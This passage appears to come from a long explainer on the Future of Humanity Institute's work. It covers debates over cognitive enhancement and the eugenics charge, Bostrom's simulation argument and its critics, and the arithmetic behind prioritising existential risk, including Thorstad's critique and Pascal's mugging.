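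However, plausible evolutionary stories are easy to invent, and someone promoting an enhancement will usually find one that supports it. Bostrom and Sandberg, for example, suggested that evolution could not get rid of the appendix because smaller ones become infected more often, and that removing it might count as an enhancement. In 2007, researchers at Duke University proposed that the appendix shelters useful gut bacteria. If they are right, surgeons would be removing a useful organ. Bostrom and Sandberg did say that their rule should accompany clinical trials, never replace them. They still supported the rule in 2021, when they restated it with Matthew van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

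### How well did enhancement work?

The philosophical arguments assumed that safe and effective enhancements would arrive. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) reviewed what was already available. They defined the field broadly, covering not only drugs, gene therapy and brain implants but also education, exercise, prenatal nutrition, memory tricks, wearable computers, the web and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

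The most conventional methods produced the largest gains. As a rule of thumb, biomedical techniques improved scores on typical laboratory tasks by 10% to 20%, while trained memorisers could improve by 1,000% or more at narrow tasks such as recalling strings of digits. Nearly all the competitors in one study of the World Memory Championships used the same ancient technique. To memorise a list, they imagined walking through a building and leaving an object in each room to represent an item. This technique is of little use in everyday life. Drugs have weaker effects but can help with any task that uses the affected kind of memory or attention.

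Modafinil was among the drugs with better evidence. It improved working memory in healthy volunteers, especially those who started with low scores. It also helped doctors and pilots who had gone without sleep, although naps worked better over 48 hours. Genetic enhancement looked distant, since each known gene variant accounted for less than 1% of the differences in intelligence between people. Bostrom and Sandberg also doubted that healthy people would want brain implants when they could control a computer more cheaply and safely with their eyes, fingers and voices.

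Bostrom and Sandberg warned that many of these findings came from small studies and that the effects would shrink when the studies were repeated. They still expected small gains to matter if enough people had them. One study they cite estimated that one extra IQ point raised income by 2.1% for men and 3.6% for women. Economists had used such figures to estimate the harm from lead in drinking water, and Bostrom and Sandberg thought it plausible that gaining a few points would do about as much good as losing the same number does harm. This applies the reversal test again, this time to economics. It is a reasonable guess, but some of a clever person's income comes from beating others to a good job, and not everyone can do that at once. The review also reports no link between intelligence and happiness.

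Bostrom and Sandberg's main complaint about policy concerned drug licensing. Regulators approve medicines that treat diseases, so a company has no straightforward way to sell a pill that merely helps healthy people concentrate. This, they argued, encourages companies and doctors to reclassify ordinary difficulties as illnesses. It also gives an advantage to well-connected patients who can find an obliging doctor. Bostrom and Sandberg preferred the model of cosmetic surgery, in which a competent adult may accept some medical risk for a benefit unrelated to health.

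They noted that a cheap pill might make society fairer by narrowing the gap between people, because several drugs seemed to help the weakest performers most. They were less reassuring about freedom, since employers and competitors could make enhancement hard to refuse. They compared this pressure with literacy, which modern societies more or less force on everyone, though how comforting that comparison is depends on how safe the pill is.

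### Cleverness and catastrophe

The most awkward objection for FHI came from its own circle. In 2008, Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson published *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. They pointed out that doing great harm is generally easier than doing great good, and that science keeps enabling smaller groups to do more damage. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, they argued, so unless it also made people kinder, it would bring closer the day when a small group could kill millions.

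Persson and Savulescu worried about even very rare malice because the danger grows with the number of people able to act on it. If one person in a million would use a doomsday weapon, the expected number of users is 0.01 when 10,000 people can build one, and ten when ten million can. They concluded that research on moral enhancement, meaning ways to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, had become urgent.

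Bostrom and Ord had anticipated part of this. They accepted that greater intelligence could create new dangers, but said it would also help people stop pandemics and notice threats that no one yet understood. The disagreement depends on whether defence would advance faster than attack, and neither side had much evidence. The reversal test can't settle it either, because a person who believes science is already moving dangerously fast may consistently say that a slower and slightly less intelligent world would be safer.

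*The Wisdom of Nature* uses a compassion drug as an example of something evolution would have had no reason to provide, because a merciful hunter-gatherer might spare an enemy who later came back to kill him. One problem with moral enhancement is that the people most likely to build a weapon are the least likely to take such a drug.

### The charge of eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the most serious accusation against this line of thought. In 2024 they published a paper on what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven related movements, starting with transhumanism. Their central claim, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is that the values behind the race to build human-level AI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create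 Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the term while Torres was editing a series of articles on modern eugenics.

The case is partly historical, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres also argue that transhumanism inherited the eugenics movement's hope of improving the human stock, its high regard for intelligence, and its prejudices about race, class and disability.

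Defenders reply that eugenics was monstrous because it was coercive. States sterilised people against their will, whereas supporters of what philosophers call "liberal eugenics" want parents to decide for themselves. The 2009 review describes the old programmes as discredited and asks why better nutrition in pregnancy, which also aims at healthier and cleverer children, doesn't arouse the same suspicion. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan attacks the label and questions whether it explains anything about the loosely connected beliefs it covers.

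The reversal test doesn't depend on Huxley, and an argument's origins don't determine whether it is sound. The reply about coercion is incomplete, however, because Bostrom and Sandberg expected social and economic pressure to limit people's freedom to refuse. Their answer to disability campaigners was also weak. Campaigners feared that selecting against impairments would express contempt for people who have them. Bostrom and Sandberg replied in their review that the same objection would apply to existing embryo tests, but many of those campaigners do object to those tests.

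The charge of prejudice is stronger against some of the evidence FHI chose. Both the review and *The Wisdom of Nature* cite a contested 2006 paper that linked inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews to high intelligence. Both treat the link as a prediction to be tested, with the aim of finding useful genes, but citing it brought speculation about ethnic differences into work that didn't need it. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He repudiated the email and said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. The episode did a lot to convince critics that the connection to eugenics was more than historical.

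### After 2010

FHI had largely moved on from enhancement by then. According to Sandberg, this was partly because the debate had settled into fixed positions and further papers were unlikely to change anyone's mind. Enhancement also looked unlikely to change much in the coming years, while catastrophic risks and AI seemed more urgent. The end of ENHANCE in 2008 presumably made the decision easier. Sandberg continued to work on enhancement, including with the Uehiro Centre on drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic attachment.

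The forecast of slow progress has held up well for drugs. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of single doses in healthy adults and found that modafinil improved performance by about 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, while amphetamine had no clear effect. These gains are small, and no drug since has made healthy people markedly cleverer. Implants have also developed roughly as the review expected. The first human patient of Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, was a paralysed man who wanted to control a computer. He had his operation in January 2024.

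The clearest success has come from one of the examples of changed trade-offs in *The Wisdom of Nature*. Bostrom and Sandberg noted that our appetites suit a world of scarce food, and suggested finding ways to reduce cravings for fat and sugar. Drugs such as semaglutide now do this for millions of people. Doctors prescribe them to treat diabetes and obesity, so they reached the market through the disease-based system that the 2009 review had criticised.

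Embryo selection is where the old arguments have become practical. Bostrom returned to the subject in 2014 with Carl Shulman, another FHI researcher. They assumed that the embryos of one couple differ in genetic potential for intelligence with a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would gain

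1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points,

provided that a test could read the genes perfectly. Real tests can't. Using the predictors of 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the likely gain at about 2.5 points.

In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling parents rankings of their embryos by predicted intelligence as well as by risk of disease. Editing an embryo's genes would allow much larger changes than choosing among existing embryos. That May, three international groups of gene and cell therapists called for a ten-year moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Within months, the San Francisco start-up Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether this could be done safely.

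## What is the simulation argument, and what did the institute add to it?

The simulation argument concerns the chance that we live in a computer simulation. For a couple of years, Bostrom tried a rough version on colleagues during conference coffee breaks. Then, on the way to the gym one evening at Yale, he saw how to make it rigorous, as he recalls in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025). The argument drew on his doctoral work on observation selection effects, the biases that arise because evidence needs an observer to collect it. He published it in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* in April 2003, more than two years before FHI began. During the FHI years, he defended the argument against critics and worked with Marcin Kulczycki, a mathematician in Kraków, to repair a mathematical error in it.

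The argument is about ancestor simulations. These are simulations that an advanced civilisation might run of its own past, in enough detail that the people in them are conscious. A civilisation could run them only after reaching technological maturity (Bostrom also calls this a "posthuman" stage), when it has built the powerful technologies that we can already see are physically possible. Bostrom concluded that at least one of these statements is true:

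1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Only the last statement is the simulation hypothesis, and Bostrom never claimed to have proved it. A person can accept the argument and still think that humanity will die out first. In *The Simulation Argument: Some Explanations* (2008), Bostrom wrote that we are "probably not simulated". Harris cites his 2005 estimate of about 20% in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. In the FAQ, Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to be more precise.

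Many readers have missed the distinction, and Bostrom's popular writing added to the confusion. The subtitle of a 2003 newspaper version, *The Simulation Argument*, described the probability that "You Are Living in a Matrix" as "Quite High".

The argument rules out a common combination of beliefs. Someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of maturing and running many ancestor simulations cannot also be confident that we are not in one. This was awkward for transhumanists, who hoped for that kind of future.

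### The arithmetic

Suppose that *C* civilisations reach our level, and that *H* people live in each before it matures or dies out. A share *p* of the civilisations mature, and each of these runs an average of *N* simulations of its whole earlier history. There are then *C* × *H* real people and *C* × *p* × *N* × *H* simulated ones. Dividing the simulated people by the total gives the simulated fraction:

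f = pN / (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in 1,000 matures and mature civilisations run an average of a million simulations each, pN is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The fraction is then 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The average could be this high even if most mature civilisations had no interest in simulations. It would still be a million if 999 of every 1,000 ran none and the other ran a billion.

Real people are in the majority only if pN is below 1. Bostrom thought mature civilisations could run so many simulations that pN would be below 1 only if almost all civilisations failed to mature or almost all mature ones had no interest in running simulations. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) repeats his estimate that a mature civilisation using the resources of one planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth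 of its computing power.

The estimate doesn't include the rest of the universe. Bostrom accepts that simulating every atom may be impossible, but a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. Computer games already draw scenery only where a player is looking.

Some physicists have tried to rule out simulation. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a simulated universe is logically impossible because a complete account of physics must contain truths that no algorithm can establish. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) points out that this confuses proving things about a system with running it. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, no program can predict the fate of every starting pattern, yet any laptop can run the game. The objection would work only if some physical processes couldn't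 be computed, and nobody has found evidence of any.

### From a fraction to a probability

Bostrom's argument also assumes that a computer program would have experiences if it did everything a brain does in enough detail, whatever hardware it ran on. If he is wrong, simulated people feel nothing, and anyone who feels something can conclude that they are not simulated.

Most specialists agree with Bostrom that computers could in principle have experiences. The median participant in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave this a 90% probability, though people who study digital minds may be more sympathetic to the idea than other experts. *Are We Sims?* disagrees with Bostrom, arguing that the hardware running a brain simulation does not resemble a brain closely enough for his purposes. Other critics compare a simulated brain to simulated water, which doesn't make anything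 wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that critics who think a simulation leaves something out must specify what physical structure is missing.

Another step is needed to get from the fraction of simulated people to the probability that you are one. Bostrom called it a "bland" principle of indifference. Suppose that 60% of people carry a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects. If you know nothing else relevant, you should think it 60% likely that you carry it. In the same way, if a fraction *x* of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing in our experience tells us which kind we are, then

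P(I am simulated, given f = x) = x.

People sometimes object that we may be an early generation, living before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom answers that the simulated people could say this too, and nearly everyone who said it would be wrong.

The principle limits what a person can reasonably believe. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that civilizations like ours either fail to reach technological maturity or don't run simulations must assign almost all of the remaining 30% to the possibility that we live in a simulation.

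### The patch

The formula contains a mistake that went unnoticed for years. It uses the same *H* for every civilisation, so it assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many people before maturity as civilisations that don't.

Suppose a universe has two civilisations. Ten trillion people live in the first, which never matures. The second matures after only 10 billion people have lived in it, and then runs 100 simulations of its history. With p at 1/2 and N at 100, the formula puts the fraction of people who are simulated at 50/51, or 98%. But the simulations contain 100 × 10 billion = 1 trillion people, while 10.01 trillion people are real, so the true fraction is 1/11.01, or about 9%. Half of all civilisations mature, every mature one runs simulations, and most people are real, so all three of Bostrom's statements are false.

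To correct the formula, let *h* be the average number of people in a simulated history and *H* the average number in a real one:

f = pNh / (pNh + H)

Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs. One is to assume that the populations don't differ by an astronomical factor, say, more than a million. If civilisations that run simulations typically had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need to average over 100 million billion to violate this assumption. A steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to reach that total, which is a very long time for a species to avoid both extinction and advanced technology.

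The repair requires more simulations. If real histories hold a million times as many people as simulated ones, the simulated fraction in the earlier example falls to 0.1%, and *N* must rise from a million to a trillion to bring it back to 99.9%. By Bostrom's estimate, one planet's computing power could run a trillion simulations in less than 12 days.

The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki ranked people by how close their births were to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. Suppose your rank is one billion. At most one person in any history has that rank. In the universe with two civilisations, there are at most two real people with your rank and 100 simulated ones, so the chance that you are simulated is at least 100/102, or about 98%, whatever the size of the first civilisation.

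Wehr (2017) tried to write both repaired versions in formal logic and found serious errors in each. Wehr corrected the errors but argued that the corrected versions were much less impressive, because the original wording had relied on vague terms for large and small quantities. The corrected formula avoids that problem because readers can put in their own numbers, though they still have to find numbers they believe.

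### Weatherson, Brueckner and Birch

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, was willing to accept every part of Bostrom's argument except the indifference principle. He imagined a woman who knows that over 90% of people like her are simulated. She also knows that last night she stubbed her toe while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about the argument, which almost nobody else has ever done. He then defined a "suman" as either a human who has had that experience or a simulated person who hasn't.

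Nearly all simulated people are sumans and nearly all humans are not, so about 90% of people are sumans. If the woman applies the principle to both properties, she should be about 90% confident that she is simulated and equally confident that she is a suman. But she stubbed her toe, so she is a suman only if she is human, and she can't be 90% confident of both. Bostrom therefore needs a reason to apply the principle to being simulated but not to being a suman.

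In a 2005 reply, which he summarises on his website *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom said that Weatherson had misread the principle. He meant it to apply before a person takes account of particular evidence about themselves. The woman can learn a lot from her toe about whether she is a suman but, he thinks, nothing about whether she is simulated.

Weatherson had also considered this reading, and his objection to it is harder to answer. He suggested that evidence may include more than how things seem. A person who sees a real dagger may have better evidence than someone who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell the difference. If so, real people may have evidence that they are real. Bostrom replied that in a world where most people like us are simulated, illusions would be too common for anyone to trust appearances in this way.

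The philosopher Anthony Brueckner made a weaker case in 2008. He took Bostrom to be arguing that we should believe we are simulated. He also argued that simulated people could not create further simulated people because they could not really build a computer, just as a brain in a vat that dreams of building another brain does not build one.

Bostrom corrected the first point and rejected the second, after comments from his FHI colleagues Sandberg, Ord and Roache. Although dreaming about a program doesn't run it, one program can run another. Programmers routinely use virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software inside other computers but do real calculations. The argument also did not depend on simulations within simulations. The outermost computer has to supply all the processing power, so its owners might respond by running fewer simulations.

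In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2012) raised the deeper objection that Bostrom relies on physics to estimate how powerful computers can become, while the indifference principle requires that our evidence leave open whether we are simulated. Such evidence can't even support the belief that we have real human hands, so it is odd to be confident about the limits of computation.

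Bostrom answers this kind of objection by arguing that one of his three statements is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the third statement is true. If we aren't, our physics is reliable and the original reasoning applies.

But Birch had anticipated this reply and showed that it doesn't tell us how likely a simulation is. Suppose, he wrote, returning to the DNA example, that you hear 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. You can trust the 60% only if you already have reason to think you are not a carrier, so you can't use it to work out your own chances. Similarly, simulated people might see physics that allows enormous computers while their simulators can run only a few simulations. Bostrom can keep his three-way conclusion, but he needs something more to get a probability from it.

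### Later estimates

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, calculated a probability just under 50%. Kipping, an astronomer, merged Bostrom's first two statements into the single hypothesis that nobody ever runs such simulations. He gave this hypothesis and its opposite 50% each. If there are *N* simulated realities and one real one, the chance of being simulated is

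½ × N / (N + 1),

which never quite reaches one half. The even split determines nearly all of this result. Giving each of Bostrom's three statements an equal share would lead to about one third instead.

In his 2022 book *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that we live in a simulation at 25% or more. He mainly argues that virtual reality is genuine reality. On this view, people in a detailed simulation have hands and live among tables, though these are ultimately made of computation. This helps Bostrom against Weatherson, because if simulated people have hands too, having hands is not evidence that we aren't simulated.

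Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, found a way round Birch's problem. Thomas, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asks what we should expect on the assumption that we are real, when we can trust our physics. Suppose that on this assumption there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected number of simulated people per real person is

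0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

Being real in a world without simulations is then nine times as likely as being real in a world with them, so these possibilities have weights of 9 and 1. By the indifference principle, being simulated in a world with simulations is 100 times as likely as being real in one, so its weight is 100. The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or ten to one. This conclusion is much stronger than Bostrom's, and it follows even though a real person would think simulations unlikely.

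Kipping and Thomas get different answers because they start from different estimates. Suppose that if there were any simulated realities, there would be a million. With Kipping's even split, a person who learned that they were real would have to put the chance of anyone running those simulations at about one in a million. Thomas starts with the real person's estimate of the chance that our descendants will run simulations, which few people would put as low as one in a million. Thomas's starting point seems better, because we have some evidence about technology and human motives.

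### What remains in dispute

Thomas's argument is still vulnerable to Weatherson's point about evidence. We ordinarily say we know that the universe is over 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably save effort by only making it look that way. Our evidence therefore strongly favours our being real if it includes the universe's actual age and emptiness, but is of little help if it includes only the appearance of them. Thomas leans towards taking the simulation seriously anyway, but philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as evidence, and this case is unlikely to settle the question.

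Kipping and Thomas also differ on how the odds would change if humans began running ancestor simulations themselves. Kipping thinks it would then be very probable that we are simulated. Thomas disagrees because most simulated worlds may contain no simulations of their own. If simulators always shut a world down before its inhabitants could run any, people who had run some would know they were not simulated.

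Advanced civilisations might also choose not to run simulations. Harris argues that a civilisation has a reason to abstain, because running simulations could lead its own simulators, if it has any, to shut it down. Bostrom replies on his website that nearly all advanced civilisations would have to abstain, since the few that didn't could create enough simulated people to outnumber the real ones.

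In *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011), an exchange posted by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, Bostrom called the argument's practical consequences "perhaps initially relatively slight" but thought they might grow with further analysis. In the FAQ, he recommends living much as one would otherwise, but thinks we should probably not run any experiment that could show decisively whether we are simulated. Simulators who wanted to study an unsuspecting civilisation might then have no reason to continue the simulation.

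## Why did it hold that existential risk should come first?

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we live in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. Asteroids came tenth out of eleven. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk.

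Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, made his fullest case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He wrote that one can argue on moral grounds that reducing existential risk is "strictly more important than any other global public good".

### What counts as an existential risk

The 2013 paper sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly). Bostrom gave an example for each combination:

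| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | One more vehicle in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | 0.01°C of warming | Thinner ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Many generations | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| All future generations | Loss of one Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

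The 2002 grid had only six cells, and its widest scope was "global". The rows added later distinguish a world tyranny that falls after ten years from one that never falls.

A risk is existential if it threatens intelligent life that began on Earth with "premature extinction", or if it could permanently destroy most of that life's potential for "desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" were not in the 2002 definition. Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, so a civilisation that uses its potential well and dies when the universe runs down has succeeded. The definition doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*, so it would not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed themselves into something better. Bostrom thought that permanently ruling out such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe.

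Nick Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. In 2002 he called them bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In 2013 he gave them plainer names and changed the boundaries slightly.

Human extinction is the obvious class. An engineered virus that spread for months before causing symptoms might kill everyone.

In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach technological maturity. A nuclear war might destroy industry after people had used up the easily extracted coal and oil, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild. Civilisation could also level off for good, or rise and collapse repeatedly.

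Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches technological maturity but irreversibly wastes most of what it could have achieved. In Bostrom's example, machines without conscious experience replace people, so the world might be rich and capable but nobody would be there to enjoy it.

Subsequent ruination means that a civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens. Bostrom included this class for completeness, since people today can do little about it except avoid the other three.

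### The argument for priority

Bostrom started from an argument by Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

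To turn this into a sum, Bostrom assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. He also assumed that Earth could sustain at least a billion people for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸. Reducing the chance of extinction by that much therefore saves

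10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

in expectation, or 100 million.

Bostrom's larger estimates assume that our descendants leave Earth. If one star in a thousand has a planet that can house a billion people for a billion years, the part of the universe we could reach has room for 10³⁴ years of human life. The estimate is far larger if minds can run on computers. He assumed that a star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a brain performs 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds at once. Over the lifetimes of all the stars within reach, this comes to at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives.

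He then supposed that this last estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, and that someone could reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Multiplying the figures gives

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

The paper puts the answer at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but Bostrom's own figures give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger. His conclusion is the same with either number, which is a reason to be wary of calculations like this.

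In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology faster. He calculated that trillions of potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. By his reckoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers mostly use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

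In 2002 Bostrom introduced the practical rule that follows, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because some risk of extinction remains whatever we do, following maximin would mean planning as if extinction were coming, in which case, he wrote, we should all start partying.

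Maxipok ignores differences between one OK outcome and another. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of an OK future worth 100 units. A project that raises the chance to 81% adds one unit of expected value, while a project that makes the OK future 1% better adds 0.8. Maxipok correctly favours the first project. But if the second made the future 2% better, it would add 1.6 units, and maxipok would still wrongly favour the first. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in the 2025 essay series *Better Futures* that improving the futures in which we survive may matter at least as much as surviving.

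### The book, the conference and the workshop

In July 2008, FHI tried to build an academic field around these dangers with a book, a three-day conference and a policy workshop. All three used the broader term "global catastrophic risk", which covers serious harm on a world scale whether or not humanity could recover. Specialists such as volcanologists could therefore take part without having a view on the argument about 10⁵² future lives.

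Bostrom edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Ćirković. Its 26 contributors covered natural disasters, nuclear war, terrorism, climate change, nanotechnology and social collapse. They also discussed how to predict and manage catastrophes. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek wrote about accidents in particle accelerators, the American judge Richard Posner about public policy, and the virologist Edwin Kilbourne about pandemics. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote two chapters, one on biases in judging risk and one on AI.

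Sandberg calls the conference an important milestone in creating a community of researchers. AI was one of several topics, and participants also answered a survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100.

The former diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell chaired the workshop that followed on 21 July. Participants met to work out what governments, especially Britain's, could do at once. Tickell (2008) summarises the talks in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*. Robin Hanson compared a modern economy to someone who trips on one stair and falls down the whole flight, because specialised societies depend so heavily on each other. William Potter, an expert on nuclear proliferation, discussed the roughly 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium scattered around the world. He thought it implausible that terrorists could soon use nuclear weapons to threaten humanity's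 survival, but saw a real risk that they could build a crude bomb. Bostrom recommended larger stocks of food, which would help in many kinds of disaster. He also warned that a government's overreaction to a terrorist attack might kill ten times as many people as the attack itself.

The workshop advised the government to fund research on the worst catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years, to plan for several at once, and to use prediction markets and other formal forecasting methods. None of the main recommendations concerned AI or depended on the value of distant generations. In 2013, Bostrom worried that new money for the field would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study. The workshop's recommendations suggest that his worry was reasonable.

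### People who may never exist

Nearly all the lives in Bostrom's sum belong to people who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom and Ord had already encountered the person-affecting view of ethics in the debate on enhancement. On this view, a person who is never born loses nothing. If everyone alive freely decided not to have children, the last generation might have a hard old age, but the 10¹⁶ missing lives would not count as a loss.

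A catastrophe would still kill everyone alive. With eight billion people, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would save 80 of them in expectation, compared with 100 million lives in his calculation. A reduction of one percentage point would save 80 million. That would justify a great deal of spending on safety, but it doesn't make existential risk categorically more important than other problems.

Bostrom replied that other moral views also condemn extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. We may also have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. These are good reasons to prevent extinction that don't require adding up future lives. But Bostrom admitted that these views may differ a lot in how much priority they give to preventing extinction.

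In 2003 Bostrom also argued that people alive today have a large personal stake, because mature technology might let them live for an extremely long time. He had noted in 2002 that if a desirable future has to include the people now alive, even a smooth transition to it eighty years from now would count as an existential disaster, since nearly all of them would be dead. The person-affecting version of his argument is therefore a reason to hurry, although he argued against haste in his main argument.

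### Thorstad on the size of the estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count but disputes how many to expect. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, we would have to keep existential risk below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about this risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century alone, and a project that makes this century safer may not reduce the risk in later ones.

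Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works through a simple model. Suppose that a century of human life is worth *v* and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r.

With a risk of 20% per century, this is four centuries' worth of life. At a billion lives per century, the expected future contains 4 billion lives, far below 10¹⁶. If we survive the present century, we gain that century and the expected future after it, together worth *v*/*r*, or 5 billion lives. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is therefore worth 50 lives. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*, or one extra century of life.

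The more dangerous we think the world will remain, the less we gain by removing a fixed amount of risk now, because something else will probably kill us soon afterwards. With a risk of 0.1% per century, the same 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would be worth 10,000 lives.

The difference matters for policy. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On one of their models, it would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad recalculated this, assuming a 20% total risk per century and a programme that affects only this century's risk, and got $250 to $1,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. He also cites demographers who expect only 20 to 30 billion more people ever to be born if fertility settles at around 1.66 children per woman.

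People who think existential risk is high can answer this objection with what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. In an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord replied that Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance, say one in a million, that the risk eventually falls to about one in a billion per year. The nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so risks that low do occur in nature.

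A one-in-a-million chance would reduce the 100 million lives to about 100, too few to support the original calculation. But Ord's own estimate is much higher, and a 1% chance would leave a million. Bostrom's conclusion therefore still holds in a weaker form for anyone who takes the possibility of lasting safety seriously, though nearly all the value comes from an unlikely and extremely long future. Ord suggested that critics would do better to question whether expected value is a good guide in such cases.

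### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom had already helped to make that problem well known. *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a three-page dialogue with a name that Yudkowsky had coined on the blog *Overcoming Bias* two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic to repay him with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Since the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is

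10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days,

and Pascal, who can find no flaw in the mathematics, hands over his wallet.

If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more. Anyone with a sufficiently extravagant story can exploit a person who always maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The dialogue offers no solution, and a note in the 2013 paper lists extremely small chances among the unresolved problems. Yet that paper's most dramatic calculation uses a change in risk of 10⁻²⁰, ten thousand times smaller than the chance Pascal gave the mugger.

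Defenders reply that one person's share in reducing the risks is tiny, but the risks themselves are not. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the EA Forum, compares this work to voting. A single ballot almost never decides an election, but few people think voters are being tricked. This is a good answer for asteroid tracking, because we can estimate how much tracking reduces the risk. It is less convincing for work whose effect nobody can measure, because the tiny probability is then a guess and the work might even do harm.

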